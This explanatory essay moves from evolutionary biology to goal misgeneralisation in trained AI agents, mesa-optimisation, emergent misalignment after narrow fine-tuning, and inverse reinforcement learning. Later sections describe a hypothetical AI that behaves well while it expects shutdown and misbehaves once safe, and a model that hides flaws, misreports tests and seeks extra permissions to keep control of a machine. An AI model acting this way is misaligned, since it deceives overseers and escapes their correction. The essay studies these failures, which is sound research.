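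Most of this evidence concerns detecting sugar, and an animal can detect something without enjoying it. In one study, insect-eating bats with apparently intact genes for the sweet receptor were indifferent to sucrose, fructose and glucose. Wolsan and Sato suggest that these bats may respond to trehalose, the main sugar in insect blood, which the study didn't test. Preference tests provide better evidence, since an animal that keeps choosing sugar water presumably finds it rewarding, though Niknafs and colleagues admit that nobody knows what sugar tastes like to a bird.

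Selection for detecting sugar is indirect evidence of selection for liking it. Selection can preserve a receptor for its role in taste only if tasting something changes what the animal does. If fruit-eating mammals kept the sugar receptor for that role, tasting sugar must have led them to do something useful, and the obvious candidate is eating more of whatever contained it. An inborn liking would have that effect, but so would a swallowing reflex or a learned preference. Human newborns look pleased when they taste sugar, which counts against a learned preference in humans.

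The losses also have some bearing on whether people like sugar because of fruit or because of milk. Kittens drink milk that contains sugar, but cats lost the receptor anyway, so getting the young to drink was not enough to preserve it. This makes the milk explanation somewhat less likely for mammals in general, though it might still be right about primates.

### Drugs

Sugar, nicotine, cocaine and other drugs all increase activity in the mesolimbic dopamine system, a group of nerve cells that helps animals learn what to approach and consume. The usual explanation is that the system evolved because it led animals to food and mates, and that the pleasure of drugs is a by-product, because drugs happen to activate it too. Researchers often say that drugs "hijack" the system. Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of 'pesticides'*, complain that most of them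 treat this as an obvious truth rather than a hypothesis that needs testing.

Sullivan, Hagen and Hammerstein (2008), in *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, point out that the most popular drugs are poisons that plants make to stop animals eating them. When researchers altered tobacco plants so that they made less nicotine, animals ate three times as much of their leaves. First-time smokers usually feel sick. It is odd that the brain recognises nicotine as a poison but also rewards people for taking it.

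Hagen and his colleagues propose that humans evolved to regulate their intake of plant toxins, taking small amounts when the benefits outweighed the harm. The main benefit they have in mind is protection against parasitic worms. Some farmers still use nicotine to rid their animals of worms, and arecoline, the drug in betel nut, also works. The two explanations seem to make different predictions:

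| Evidence | If drugs hijack the reward system | If humans evolved to regulate toxins |
|---|---|---|
| Defences against plant toxins | Few, because drugs are new | Many |
| Children | Use drugs if they can get them | Avoid drugs |
| Women of childbearing age | No reason to use less than men | Use less than men |
| People cured of worms | No change in drug use | Use less |

The evidence on defences comes from cytochrome P450 enzymes, which break down drugs and plant toxins in the liver. If our ancestors had rarely encountered such toxins, mutations that damaged these enzymes could have spread, as mutations in T1R2 did among cats. Sullivan and colleagues cite a study of 11 of these genes in 93 people of varied ancestry. It calculated the ratio of genetic differences that alter the enzyme to differences that leave it unchanged, adjusted for how many mutations of each type are possible. This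 ratio should be about 1 if altering the enzyme does no harm. It was 0.27, and for CYP2A6, the main enzyme that breaks down nicotine, it was 0.08. Selection has evidently been removing altered versions, although about 4% of Japanese people have no working CYP2A6.

This is good evidence that human ancestors were exposed to plant toxins, but anyone who eats wild plants needs such enzymes, whether or not they seek out drugs. Tobacco can't be the reason selection preserved CYP2A6 in most human ancestors, because it grew in the Americas, and Hagen and colleagues call human exposure to nicotine an evolutionary novelty. They think that people evolved to regulate broad classes of toxins and that the mechanism also works on new ones.

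The hijack explanation could also be true even if our ancestors were exposed to plant toxins. A few chemicals might set off the reward system by accident, and selection might never have produced a defense that didn't also make food less rewarding. Sullivan and colleagues accept that such accidents are possible, but they ask why nausea doesn't put people off. A defender of the hijack explanation might also answer that smoking and injecting get a drug to the brain much faster than chewing a leaf does. Sullivan and colleagues reply that people have probably been smoking and chewing plants for over 100,000 years, though they infer this from how simple the methods are.

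Smokers adjust how they smoke when the nicotine content of their cigarettes changes, which keeps the amount in their blood fairly constant. Hagen and colleagues take this as evidence for an evolved regulator. But smokers could learn to do this, since too much nicotine makes them feel ill and too little leaves them craving more.

Hagen and colleagues find stronger support in the ages at which people use drugs. Children love sugar, so their reward system works, and under the hijack hypothesis they should like drugs too. If people evolved to regulate toxins, children should avoid drugs, because nicotine and similar substances can damage a developing brain. In an international survey of 85,052 people, drug users reported almost no use before the age of ten, apart from some alcohol. Use rose steeply from about twelve, and almost everyone who would ever try a drug had done so by twenty.

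People may misremember or lie about such things, so Hagen and colleagues also looked at blood tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. A smoker usually has around 100 nanograms per millilitre. Of 5,932 American children aged three to ten, 1,111 of whom lived with a smoker, 99.4% had 10 or less. The highest value was 32.4, in a four-year-old, which heavy exposure to other people's smoke could explain.

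One objection is that adults don't let children smoke. Hagen and colleagues respond by pointing to coffee, which contains a rewarding drug but is legal for children. American children hardly drink coffee either, and they start in adolescence, much as smokers do. This suggests that bans aren't the whole explanation.

It is weak evidence against the hijack hypothesis, however, because that hypothesis is about what a drug does once it reaches the brain. A child who spits out coffee because it is bitter never finds out whether caffeine is rewarding. Children are more sensitive than adults to some bitter tastes and fussier about food, and people who accept the hijack hypothesis can agree that both traits may well have evolved as protection against poisonous plants. The two sides disagree about whether a child would come to want the drug if its taste weren't a problem.

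Soft drinks could help test this, because sugar hides the bitterness of caffeine. American children get about as much caffeine from soft drinks as adults do, but they may be drinking them for the sugar. Researchers could give children the same sweet drink in two flavours, with caffeine in only one, and see whether they came to prefer that flavour.

Hagen and colleagues predict that women evolved stronger defences against toxins, which can harm a fetus or a breastfed baby, and so use fewer drugs than men. In hunter-gatherer societies, women typically have their first child at about 19 and five or six children in all, roughly three years apart. They are therefore pregnant or breastfeeding for most of their late teens, twenties and thirties. In nearly every country, more men than women smoke. Women often hide their smoking, but this explains only part of the difference. In South Korea, cotinine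 tests put women's smoking rate at 2.36 times the rate they had reported, but it was still only 13.9%, compared with 50.0% for men.

The neuroscientist Jill Becker and her colleagues, who accept the hijack hypothesis, argue that females are more vulnerable to drugs than males. Women progress faster than men from first using a drug to depending on it, and female rats learn to take cocaine faster than males. Hagen and colleagues object that, if so, women should use more drugs than men. But this doesn't follow, because women could become dependent faster and still be less likely to start, for instance if their families disapprove.

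Social causes must be part of the explanation, because the gap between the sexes in drinking and smoking has narrowed among younger people in some countries much faster than genes could change. Hagen and colleagues can reply that contraception now allows women to take drugs without endangering a baby. That may be true, but then their hypothesis is compatible with both a large gap and a small one. They also make a more useful prediction, that the gap should be widest during the childbearing years and shrink after menopause. To test it, researchers would need to follow the same women as they aged, since older women also grew up with different attitudes to smoking.

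The prediction about worms would separate the explanations best. The tobacco hornworm, a caterpillar that eats tobacco leaves, is an example of an animal that can benefit from eating a poison, but only when it has a more harmful parasite. Nicotine makes healthy caterpillars grow less efficiently, but it protects them from a wasp whose larvae live inside them. Caterpillars that already had these parasites grew better with nicotine in their food than without it.

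Sullivan and colleagues proposed similar tests on people but didn't carry them out. Researchers could compare drug use with rates of worm infection, or give people a deworming medicine and see whether they smoked less afterwards. Suppose researchers gave the medicine to a random half of the smokers in a place where worms are common. If the treated half then smoked less than the untreated half, the hijack hypothesis alone would not explain the difference, but if both halves smoked equally, the parasite hypothesis would lose much of its support. The parasite hypothesis also requires that nicotine and arecoline clear worms from humans, and Sullivan and colleagues said they knew of no quantitative studies of how well either drug does this.

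The enzymes make it unlikely that our ancestors rarely encountered plant toxins. But the evidence from enzymes, age and sex is about equally likely whether people evolved to seek out toxins or only to survive and avoid them, so it doesn't favour the parasite hypothesis over a more careful version of the hijack hypothesis.

### The female orgasm

A man's orgasm normally accompanies ejaculation, so it is easy to see how selection could have favoured it. Women can conceive without an orgasm. *The female orgasm and the homology concept in evolutionary biology* (Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa, 2022) describes several proposals about how orgasm might still have increased the number of children women had.

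One proposal is that contractions of the womb during orgasm draw in sperm. This predicts that orgasm helps sperm travel and that women who have more orgasms tend to have more children. According to Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa, current evidence suggests that orgasm does not help move sperm, and researchers have found no correlation with the number of children. The evidence about sperm counts more strongly against the proposal, because the number of children is a poor guide to past reproduction in populations that use contraception.

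Another proposal is that orgasm rewards women for having sex with a long-term partner and so strengthens the bond between them. But intercourse alone does not reliably lead to orgasm in women. Some supporters of adaptive explanations suggested in response that orgasm helps women choose a mate, because they prefer men who take the trouble to arouse them. This might be true, but it uses the main evidence against one adaptive explanation as evidence for another. Testing it would require a new prediction, for example about which men women stay with.

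The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd reviewed such explanations in her 2005 book *The Case of the Female Orgasm* and found that none had solid evidence. She argued that biologists had overlooked statistical faults in the studies of sperm because they expected female sexuality to serve reproduction. They also hadn't compared their explanations with the possibility that the female orgasm is a by-product, which is a mistake like testing a hypothesis only against weak rivals.

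Lloyd favours the by-product explanation, which the anthropologist Donald Symons proposed in the 1970s and Gould later developed. The penis and the clitoris grow from the same structure in the embryo. Selection favoured orgasm in men because it accompanies ejaculation, and women have orgasms because they share much of the same development. Men have nipples for a similar reason. Some critics felt that the by-product explanation made women's pleasure a lesser version of men's, but Lloyd answered that a trait's value doesn't depend on whether it has an evolutionary function.

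To test the by-product explanation, Lloyd and Kim Wallen compared the clitoris with the penis. They found that clitoral length varies more, and argued that this suggests weaker selection on the clitoris. Other researchers dispute the argument. Even if it is correct, selection might favour orgasm without affecting the size of the clitoris. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy objected to the by-product explanation, arguing that selection on men can't explain the particular size, position and nerve supply of the clitoris. A brain-imaging study found that orgasm activates the pituitary gland in women, but ejaculation doesn't in men. Such differences show that the female orgasm is not just a copy of the male one, but not that the differences led anyone to have more children.

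In 2016, the biologists Mihaela Pavličev and Günter Wagner proposed that the female orgasm has a much older origin, as the remnant of a reflex in which mating causes the ovaries to release eggs. Rabbits, cats, ferrets and camels have this reflex. Pavličev and Wagner argue that early mammals had it too, and that it was triggered by stimulation of the clitoris, which in such species is usually inside or very near the vagina. In their account, some lineages, including ours, later began to ovulate without mating, and the clitoris moved further from the vagina.

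If orgasm in women and ovulation in rabbits depend on the same inherited mechanism, a drug that suppresses one should suppress the other. The antidepressant fluoxetine (Prozac) often delays or prevents orgasm in people. PBS's *Rabbit study hints at the origins of the female orgasm* describes an experiment, published in 2019, in which Pavličev and her colleagues gave fluoxetine to 12 female rabbits for two weeks, mated each with the same male, and examined their ovaries a day later. The treated rabbits had released about 30% fewer eggs than untreated rabbits mated with the same male.

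To check whether the drug had harmed the ovaries, the researchers gave another group of rabbits fluoxetine, followed by a hormone that makes the ovaries release eggs without any signal from the brain. This time fluoxetine made little difference, so it seems to have weakened some step between mating and the signal that reaches the ovaries.

The biologist Marlene Zuk, who wasn't involved, objected that other effects of fluoxetine might explain the drop, since it alters the physiology of several species. *Fluoxetine Disrupts Ovarian Serotonin Signaling and Oocyte Competence in Mice* reports that the drug acts inside the ovary in mice. The hormone control makes an ovarian effect a less likely explanation for the rabbits, but a large enough dose of hormone might force eggs even from ovaries that the drug has weakened. Fluoxetine might also dampen many reflexes that pass through the brain, in which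 case the result would be weak evidence about orgasm in particular. Basanta and Nuño de la Rosa also mention the possibility that ovulation in rabbits and orgasm in women evolved separately and both happen to be sensitive to the drug.

Pavličev and Wagner's hypothesis passed a test it could have failed, which counts in its favor. A better test would compare drugs that suppress orgasm in people with drugs that have similar side effects but don't affect orgasm. If only the drugs that suppress orgasm reduced ovulation in rabbits, it would be much harder to attribute the reduction to some other effect.

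Some critics reject the comparison. "There's no such thing as orgasm in rabbits", the neuroendocrinologist Julie Bakker told *Scientific American*. Wagner and Pavličev define orgasm as a reflex in which stimulation leads the brain to release hormones, because researchers can look for that in any mammal. This definition is reasonable for tracing the reflex, but it leaves out pleasure, which is what makes orgasm rewarding. Even if women inherited the reflex from an ancestor that needed it to ovulate, that ancestor may have felt no pleasure.

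### Why a trait arose and why it persists

The rabbit experiment can't show whether Lloyd is right, because her explanation and Pavličev and Wagner's may both be true. Lloyd suggested that a connection with ovulation might explain where the female orgasm came from, while shared development with men explains why women still have it. Whatever its origin, it could also persist because it strengthens the bond with a partner. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the female orgasm first appeared in humans or other primates.

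Biologists therefore have to say which stage of a trait's history they are explaining. The selection that produced a trait and the selection that preserved it may have had different causes, and one of them may not have happened. The evidence on sweetness mostly concerns preservation. The T1R genes are more than 400 million years old, and their loss in cats and otters can't show why an ancient fish first had them. In hummingbirds, by contrast, the change from an umami receptor to a sugar receptor is evidence about an origin.

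If the female orgasm once triggered ovulation and no longer does, one has to explain why it hasn't disappeared. Several otter lineages have lost the sweet receptor since their ancestors stopped eating sugary food, though this took millions of years. But a mutation can disable the sweet receptor without harming the umami receptor by breaking T1R2, which only the sweet receptor uses. Both receptors need T1R3. Cats can't taste sugar but have kept T1R3, probably at least in part because a mutation that broke it would stop them tasting meat properly.

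Similarly, if the by-product explanation of orgasm is right, mutations that removed it in women would also tend to impair men. The sexes should therefore share the genes that orgasm depends on. Genetic studies have found no clear correlation between the genes that affect how easily women have orgasms and those that affect orgasm in men, which seems to count against the prediction, though Wallen and colleagues dispute this. Such studies can detect only genes that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone has the same working versions of the genes that make orgasm possible, both sexes could share those genes without their showing up in these studies. Rare mutations that abolish orgasm would be more informative, because researchers could check whether they affect brothers and sisters alike.

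## How a learned goal can differ from the training objective

An engineer who trains a program can read the reward code to find out what the training process scored, whereas biologists have no such code to read for the female orgasm. But as with the yellow keys, the score can't distinguish two programs that act identically throughout training, even if they would act quite differently in a new environment.

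Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state this as a lemma. They describe an environment by a set of variables that affect one another, and a distribution says how likely the different situations are. "Every key is yellow" could describe one distribution and "half the keys are blue" another. S is the set of distributions used in training, U is the training objective and Ũ is some other goal. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. An agent is robustly capable at a goal, on a set of distributions, if its policy is the best possible one for that goal on each of them. They then define three further terms:

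- Training is ambiguous between U and Ũ if, on every distribution in S, exactly the same policies are best for both.
- Ũ substantially diverges from U if there is some distribution on which every policy that is best for Ũ does very badly by U.
- An agent goal misgeneralises if it is robustly capable at U on S, but on new distributions it is robustly capable at some Ũ and does very badly by U.

Lemma 1 concerns a training procedure that may produce any agent robustly capable at U on S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, the procedure may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises.

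The proof uses an agent that always follows the best policy for Ũ. Because training is ambiguous, the agent's policies are also best for U on S, so the procedure may produce this agent. But Ũ diverges from U, so the agent does very badly by U on some new distribution.

Suppose a level ends when the program picks something up. U gives a point for a key, and Ũ gives a point for anything yellow. If every key in training is yellow and nothing else is, the same policies are best under both. In a new level with a blue key and a yellow coin, the best policy for Ũ takes the coin and scores 0 under U.

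The lemma depends heavily on the assumption that training may produce any agent that performs perfectly on S. Real training procedures find some solutions much more easily than others, and if the engineer's procedure always produced programs that pursue keys, the yellow keys would do no harm. But she would have to know this about her procedure, and she couldn't learn it from the reward code. The lemma also shows only that misgeneralisation may happen, not how likely it is.

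### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a trained agent can learn a goal that differs from its training objective. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging enemies on the way.

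The researchers then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that agents that had seen the coin only in the rightmost fifth of a level learned to collect it anywhere.

Shah and colleagues also tested the original agent with an invisible coin, and it scored almost as well as with a visible one, so it had apparently been collecting coins mostly by bumping into them. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have attracted their agent a little.

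A small amount of variety in training doesn't always help so much. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Placing the cheese randomly within a region around the corner during training helped, but the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, perhaps because heading for the corner and then looking for the cheese still worked in every training maze.

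An agent can learn a goal that differs from the training objective even when the two don't match exactly during training. In one of Shah and colleagues' games, agents gained a point for each apple and lost one when a monster caught them. Shields earned no points but protected agents from monsters. Agents trained in 25-step games nearly always had monsters around them, so they concentrated on shields. When these agents played 200-step games, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept favoring shields over apples. In training they had earned points for apples and never for shields, so they had evidence of what was rewarded, but preferring shields had lowered their scores very little. Agents trained in 100-step games had experienced play after the monsters were gone, and they switched to apples.

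Variety works only if the engineer thinks of the right things to vary. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports a remedy for cases where she didn't. An agent trained in the usual way, with the coin at the end of the level, continued to learn in levels where the coin was elsewhere. It received no information about reward in those levels but, according to the paper, learned to go for the coin. Levels without rewards can show an agent that the coin and the end of the level are separate, but not which one the designers cared about. The learning algorithm must therefore contain some assumption that favours the coin, and that assumption would need testing on other pairs of goals.

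Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralisation, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is. The researchers suggest measuring its frequency by varying features that never changed in training and counting how often a wrong goal appears.

### Wrong goals, bad rewards and lost skills

A trained program can also fail because its reward was badly written or because it lacks the skills for a new situation. Shah and colleagues distinguish these failures from goal misgeneralisation using an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it lost its competence and got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed that partner skilfully around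 the obstacles, lost points at nearly every sphere and did much worse than an agent moving at random. This second failure is goal misgeneralisation because the reward code was correct and the agent still had its skills.

If the designers had mistakenly given points for staying close to the partner, the same behaviour would have scored well. An engineer can therefore first score the bad behaviour with the original reward code. If it scores highly, she wrote the wrong reward. If it scores badly, she has to find out whether the program was capable of doing what she wanted. Shah and colleagues count it as capable if a little further training or a change of instructions would be enough to make it do so.

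The check needs a reliable record of what training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suggest that its training contained mostly innocent questions, for which "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless it would do harm" earn the same reward. But the people rating its answers were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the advice on stealing, in which case the model did what its reward encouraged.

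Friedl and colleagues show how small the difference can be. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and a program earns a point for matching her label. If she makes predictable mistakes in training, the best policy is to reproduce them, so the flawed reward leads every robustly capable program to learn to give the label she would give, even when it is wrong. If all her labels are correct in training but she would miss subtler faults later, then "give the correct label" and "give the label she would give" earn the same reward in training, and by Lemma 1 the program may learn either.

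Langosco and colleagues propose a numerical test for telling a wrong goal from a loss of competence. It compares a path's probability if the program is pursuing a goal with its probability if the program is following fixed rules that respond only to what is immediately in front of it. On a 20×20 grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the wrong square came from something with a goal, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. But the researchers constructed these paths themselves, and the test requires a list of all the goals a program might have, which can rarely be made outside a small grid.

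### Predicting preferences from a training history

When several goals would have scored equally well in training, an engineer can't tell from that fact alone which one her program will learn. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to use agents' training history to predict which goal they would learn. The agents were trained to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes on an 8×8 grid. They gained 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. When a red cross was the only object in the maze, an agent could score equally well by pursuing crosses, red things or anything that wasn't a wall.

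Brown and Young trained 12 agents on one object each, using three colours and four shapes. They then trained copies of each agent on a second object, which could be any of the eight red or black ones, producing 96 more agents. Another 190 agents had training histories in which a maze could also contain a distractor, an object worth nothing, bringing the total to 298.

They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects from a set of 24. The set included one colour and two shapes that had never been part of a goal. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs and recorded which object the agent reached first, or that it had reached neither after 200 steps.

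Nothing in training required the choices to be consistent. An agent might have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, using the Elo system that chess players use for their ratings:

Pr(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400))

An object that leads another by 200 points should win about 76% of the time. Brown and Young calculated the scores from three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, they correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This suggests the agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even among objects they had never been trained to reach. But the predictions were based on each agent's other choices, so they don't show that anyone could have predicted its preferences from its training.

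Shape usually influenced the 108 agents trained without distractors more than colour did. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred cross-shaped objects to red ones, although an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects. Crosses had the most influence of any feature, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the least. Langosco and colleagues had found a preference for colour in a different maze game. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Whether colour or shape has more influence therefore seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes, and probably also on the network and how it is trained.

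Goals learned early in training also persisted. An agent trained first on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. Someone who knew only what the last stage rewarded would not have expected this, just as a biologist who knows only that a songbird now eats seeds may not expect it to like sugar.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. An agent trained first on another red shape and then on red crosses ended up with a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on red crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. If a rat has already learned that a light signals food, it learns little about a tone that the experimenter later adds to the light.

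### How the prediction works

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. Each agent in their data is a network with 4.8 million adjustable numbers, but they represent it with ten. These determine how much the agent values each colour and shape, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If the object is alone in a maze, the agent reaches it with probability eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ). The method simulates training by repeatedly adjusting the ten numbers in the direction that makes the agent more likely to reach the rewarded object, until that object's value approaches a fixed target.

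Some features gain value faster than others. If we ignore the smaller effects that training on one feature has on the value of another, and suppose that training continues until the target is reached, the method reduces to this rule for each feature of the rewarded object:

gain in value = (feature's learning rate / sum of the object's two learning rates) × (target − object's present value)

Brown and Young's fitted numbers give a target of about 1.43 and learning rates of about 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds. Suppose for simplicity that every feature starts with a value of zero. Training on red crosses then gives these values:

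cross: 8.9/13.4 × 1.43 = 0.95

red: 4.5/13.4 × 1.43 = 0.48

The agent will value shape twice as much as colour. If it trains on red diamonds first, red gets 0.80 and diamonds get 0.63. When it then trains on red crosses, a red cross already has a value of 0.80, so only 0.63 is left to gain. Crosses get 0.42 of this and red gets 0.21. The agent ends with 1.01 for red, 0.63 for diamonds and 0.42 for crosses. The calculation reproduces all the main patterns: red is stronger, diamonds keep their value because nothing in the second stage changed it, and crosses have less than half the value they would have had without the first stage.

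The full method uses 57 fitted numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents. To test it, Brown and Young fitted these numbers to three quarters of the training histories and predicted the preferences of the agents with the remaining histories. They measured the error by how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones, and compared the method with simpler versions:

| Method of prediction | Error on agents left out of the fitting |
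|---|---|
| Full method | 0.153 |
| Ignoring the order of the two stages | 0.155 |
| Ignoring effects of one feature on another | 0.179 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 |
| Giving every outcome the same probability | 0.368 |

Knowing what the first stage was helps a lot, but also knowing that it came first adds little. The difference between the top two rows is smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The calculation with red diamonds suggests that order matters when the goals share a feature, but those cases account for little of the overall variation.

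The method also did fairly well on kinds of training it hadn't been fitted to. When fitted only to agents with one goal, it predicted the preferences of agents with two goals with an error of 0.185, about half the error from giving every outcome the same probability.

Brown and Young also report that the method identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs, again leaving out near-ties. This fell to 79.03% when they compared only the two objects, without the outcome of reaching neither. Both figures come from the data they had used for fitting, but are probably not very inflated, since the error was almost the same for agents left out of the fitting (0.153) as for the whole set (0.151).

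All the agents used the same type of network and learning algorithm, and Brown and Young trained only one agent for each history. They also supplied the method in advance with the two features that mattered, colour and shape. In CoinRun, a method based only on the coin's appearance would have missed the goal the agent learned, which was to move in a particular direction. An engineer with a large, unfamiliar system would have neither such a list of features nor hundreds of similar systems whose preferences she had already measured.

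### Internal optimisers and reinforced dispositions

Researchers disagree about what form a learned goal takes inside a system. Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that a trained system may itself be an optimiser. As Shah and colleagues describe the idea, the system contains a search procedure that looks for ways to achieve an explicitly represented objective. A chess program works like this if it considers possible moves and chooses the one that leads to the best position. In what Hubinger and colleagues called mesa-optimisation, training rather than a programmer would have produced both the search and the objective. This internal objective could be the same as the training objective or a proxy for it.

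In Turner's 2022 account, when an action earns a reward during training, the algorithm changes the network so that it is more likely to act that way in similar situations. Reward therefore strengthens whatever produced the action, and can do so even if the system doesn't know that reward exists. On this account, training a program with points for coins might give it a tendency to approach coins, or to run right, without making it want points.

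The two accounts are compatible in some cases, because reinforcement could strengthen an internal search for coins. But if a system is mostly a collection of reinforced tendencies, its behaviour should depend on cues present when it was rewarded, and its tendencies may conflict. An optimiser with one objective should instead find new ways of reaching the same outcome when the usual ones stop working. An optimiser might also behave well for the wrong reason. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that has a different goal from its designers' but knows they will shut it down if it misbehaves. It would act exactly like a system with the right goal during training, and could start misbehaving whenever it judged that it was safe. A system of simple tendencies has no such plan, so its failures should be easier to predict from how a new situation resembles those in training.

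The agent that followed a bad partner supports one part of Turner's account. It could observe its past reward, so it could in principle have noticed that it was losing points and tried another order, but it kept following. This is good evidence that it wasn't pursuing reward. However, it could have been either following out of habit or looking for ways to stay near its partner.

Langosco and colleagues found something similar in CoinRun. Their learning algorithm trains two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was next to the wall at the end of the level, and the coin had no clear effect on them. The researchers then made the wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, away from the place the critic rated highest.

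The actor and critic would be hard to describe as a single optimiser with one objective. However, this algorithm uses the critic only to train the actor, not to choose actions. The result shows that reward can train two parts of one system towards different proxies, but it leaves open whether the actor was searching for anything.

Brown and Young's results are also compatible with both accounts. Their prediction method closely resembles psychologists' models of conditioning, in which reward strengthens whatever cues are present, and its success suggests that reinforcement explains much of how the agents acquired their preferences. But an internal optimiser whose objective adds up points for colour and shape would choose just as consistently. A better experiment would give an agent a new way to reach a familiar goal, such as a switch that opens a wall between it and a red cross. If the agent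 had learned in mazes without crosses what switches do, and then used one to reach a cross at its first opportunity, a simple tendency to approach crosses would not explain its behaviour.

Goal misgeneralisation, as Langosco and colleagues and Shah and colleagues define it, doesn't depend on whether a system represents its goal or wants anything. Shah and colleagues say that a system has a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there.

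### Narrow training that changes a language model broadly

The distinction between goals and habits is harder to apply to language models, because most of what they do is write text. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten example dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown letters and then works out a sum. When they then gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, but the experiment gives no way to tell this goal from a habit of asking a question first.

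Since 2025, researchers have found that narrow training can cause much broader changes in behavior. Jan Betley and colleagues further trained the language model GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

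A further experiment makes it unlikely that writing insecure code was enough to cause the change. When the training examples contained the same kind of code but the user asked for it for a computer security class, the model showed almost none of the hostility. So what it learned depended on what the code implied about its writer. A tendency to act like someone who deceives users would explain why the effect spread to other subjects. The training objective doesn't distinguish that tendency from a narrow habit of inserting security flaws, because both fit the examples.

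In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule for one kind of narrow training to see whether the model could learn the task equally well and stay better behaved elsewhere. They found no strong examples. It may still be possible, since they tried only one kind of training, but the result suggests that the broad change in behavior is not a rare accident of a particular schedule.

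They also found that the harm varied across test questions. From the model's internal activity when it read a question before the narrow training, they could partly predict how well it would behave on that question afterwards. The training also changed this activity in partly similar ways for training prompts and unrelated test questions. Both findings suggest that the training strengthened something the model could already do, much as a second goal strengthened an existing preference for red in Brown and Young's agents.

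These experiments show that a model can acquire a broad disposition that nobody trained it to have, but they are much weaker evidence that it has a goal. A model that outputs the claim that AI should rule the world one time in five may only be producing the kind of sentence a villain would write. Stronger evidence would be different actions that all served the same end. For example, a model with access to a computer might hide a flaw in one task, misreport a test in another and ask for extra permissions in a third, with each step helping it keep control of the same machine. Researchers would also need to check that it stopped doing these things when they no longer served that end, because a model that was just acting maliciously would have no reason to stop.

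## Inferring a trained system's goal from its behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to calculate a single goal that would explain many different actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the task as finding a reward function from observed behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal. They thought it could help machines learn skills by example and reveal what reward a "natural system", such as an animal, is maximising.

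### From behaviour to rewards

The observer needs a record of what the agent does in each state, or situation it can be in, and a model of the environment that lists the actions available in each state and where they lead. She also needs a discount factor γ, which sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. She then takes a candidate reward function and, for each state, calculates the total discounted reward that would follow from the agent's usual action and from each alternative. The candidate passes if the usual action is at least as good as every alternative in every state. Ng and Russell derived a condition that describes all the reward functions that pass, so she doesn't have to test them one at a time.

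Suppose an agent can go to either of two states, A and B, at every step, and it always goes to B and stays there. If rewards depend only on where a step ends, a candidate reward function is consistent with this behaviour whenever the reward for B is at least as high as the reward for A. Rewards of 1 for B and 0 for A fit, and so do rewards of 1,000 for B and −1,000 for A.

A reward of zero for everything also passes, whatever the behaviour, because every action is then equally good. The blog post *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that Ng and Russell noticed this. Requiring the observed behaviour to be strictly better than the alternatives would exclude zero, but a reward of one millionth for B would still pass. Many methods therefore choose the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the largest margin, with some limit on the size of the rewards.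 This produces a single answer, but the choice is a convention and the behaviour gives no evidence for it.

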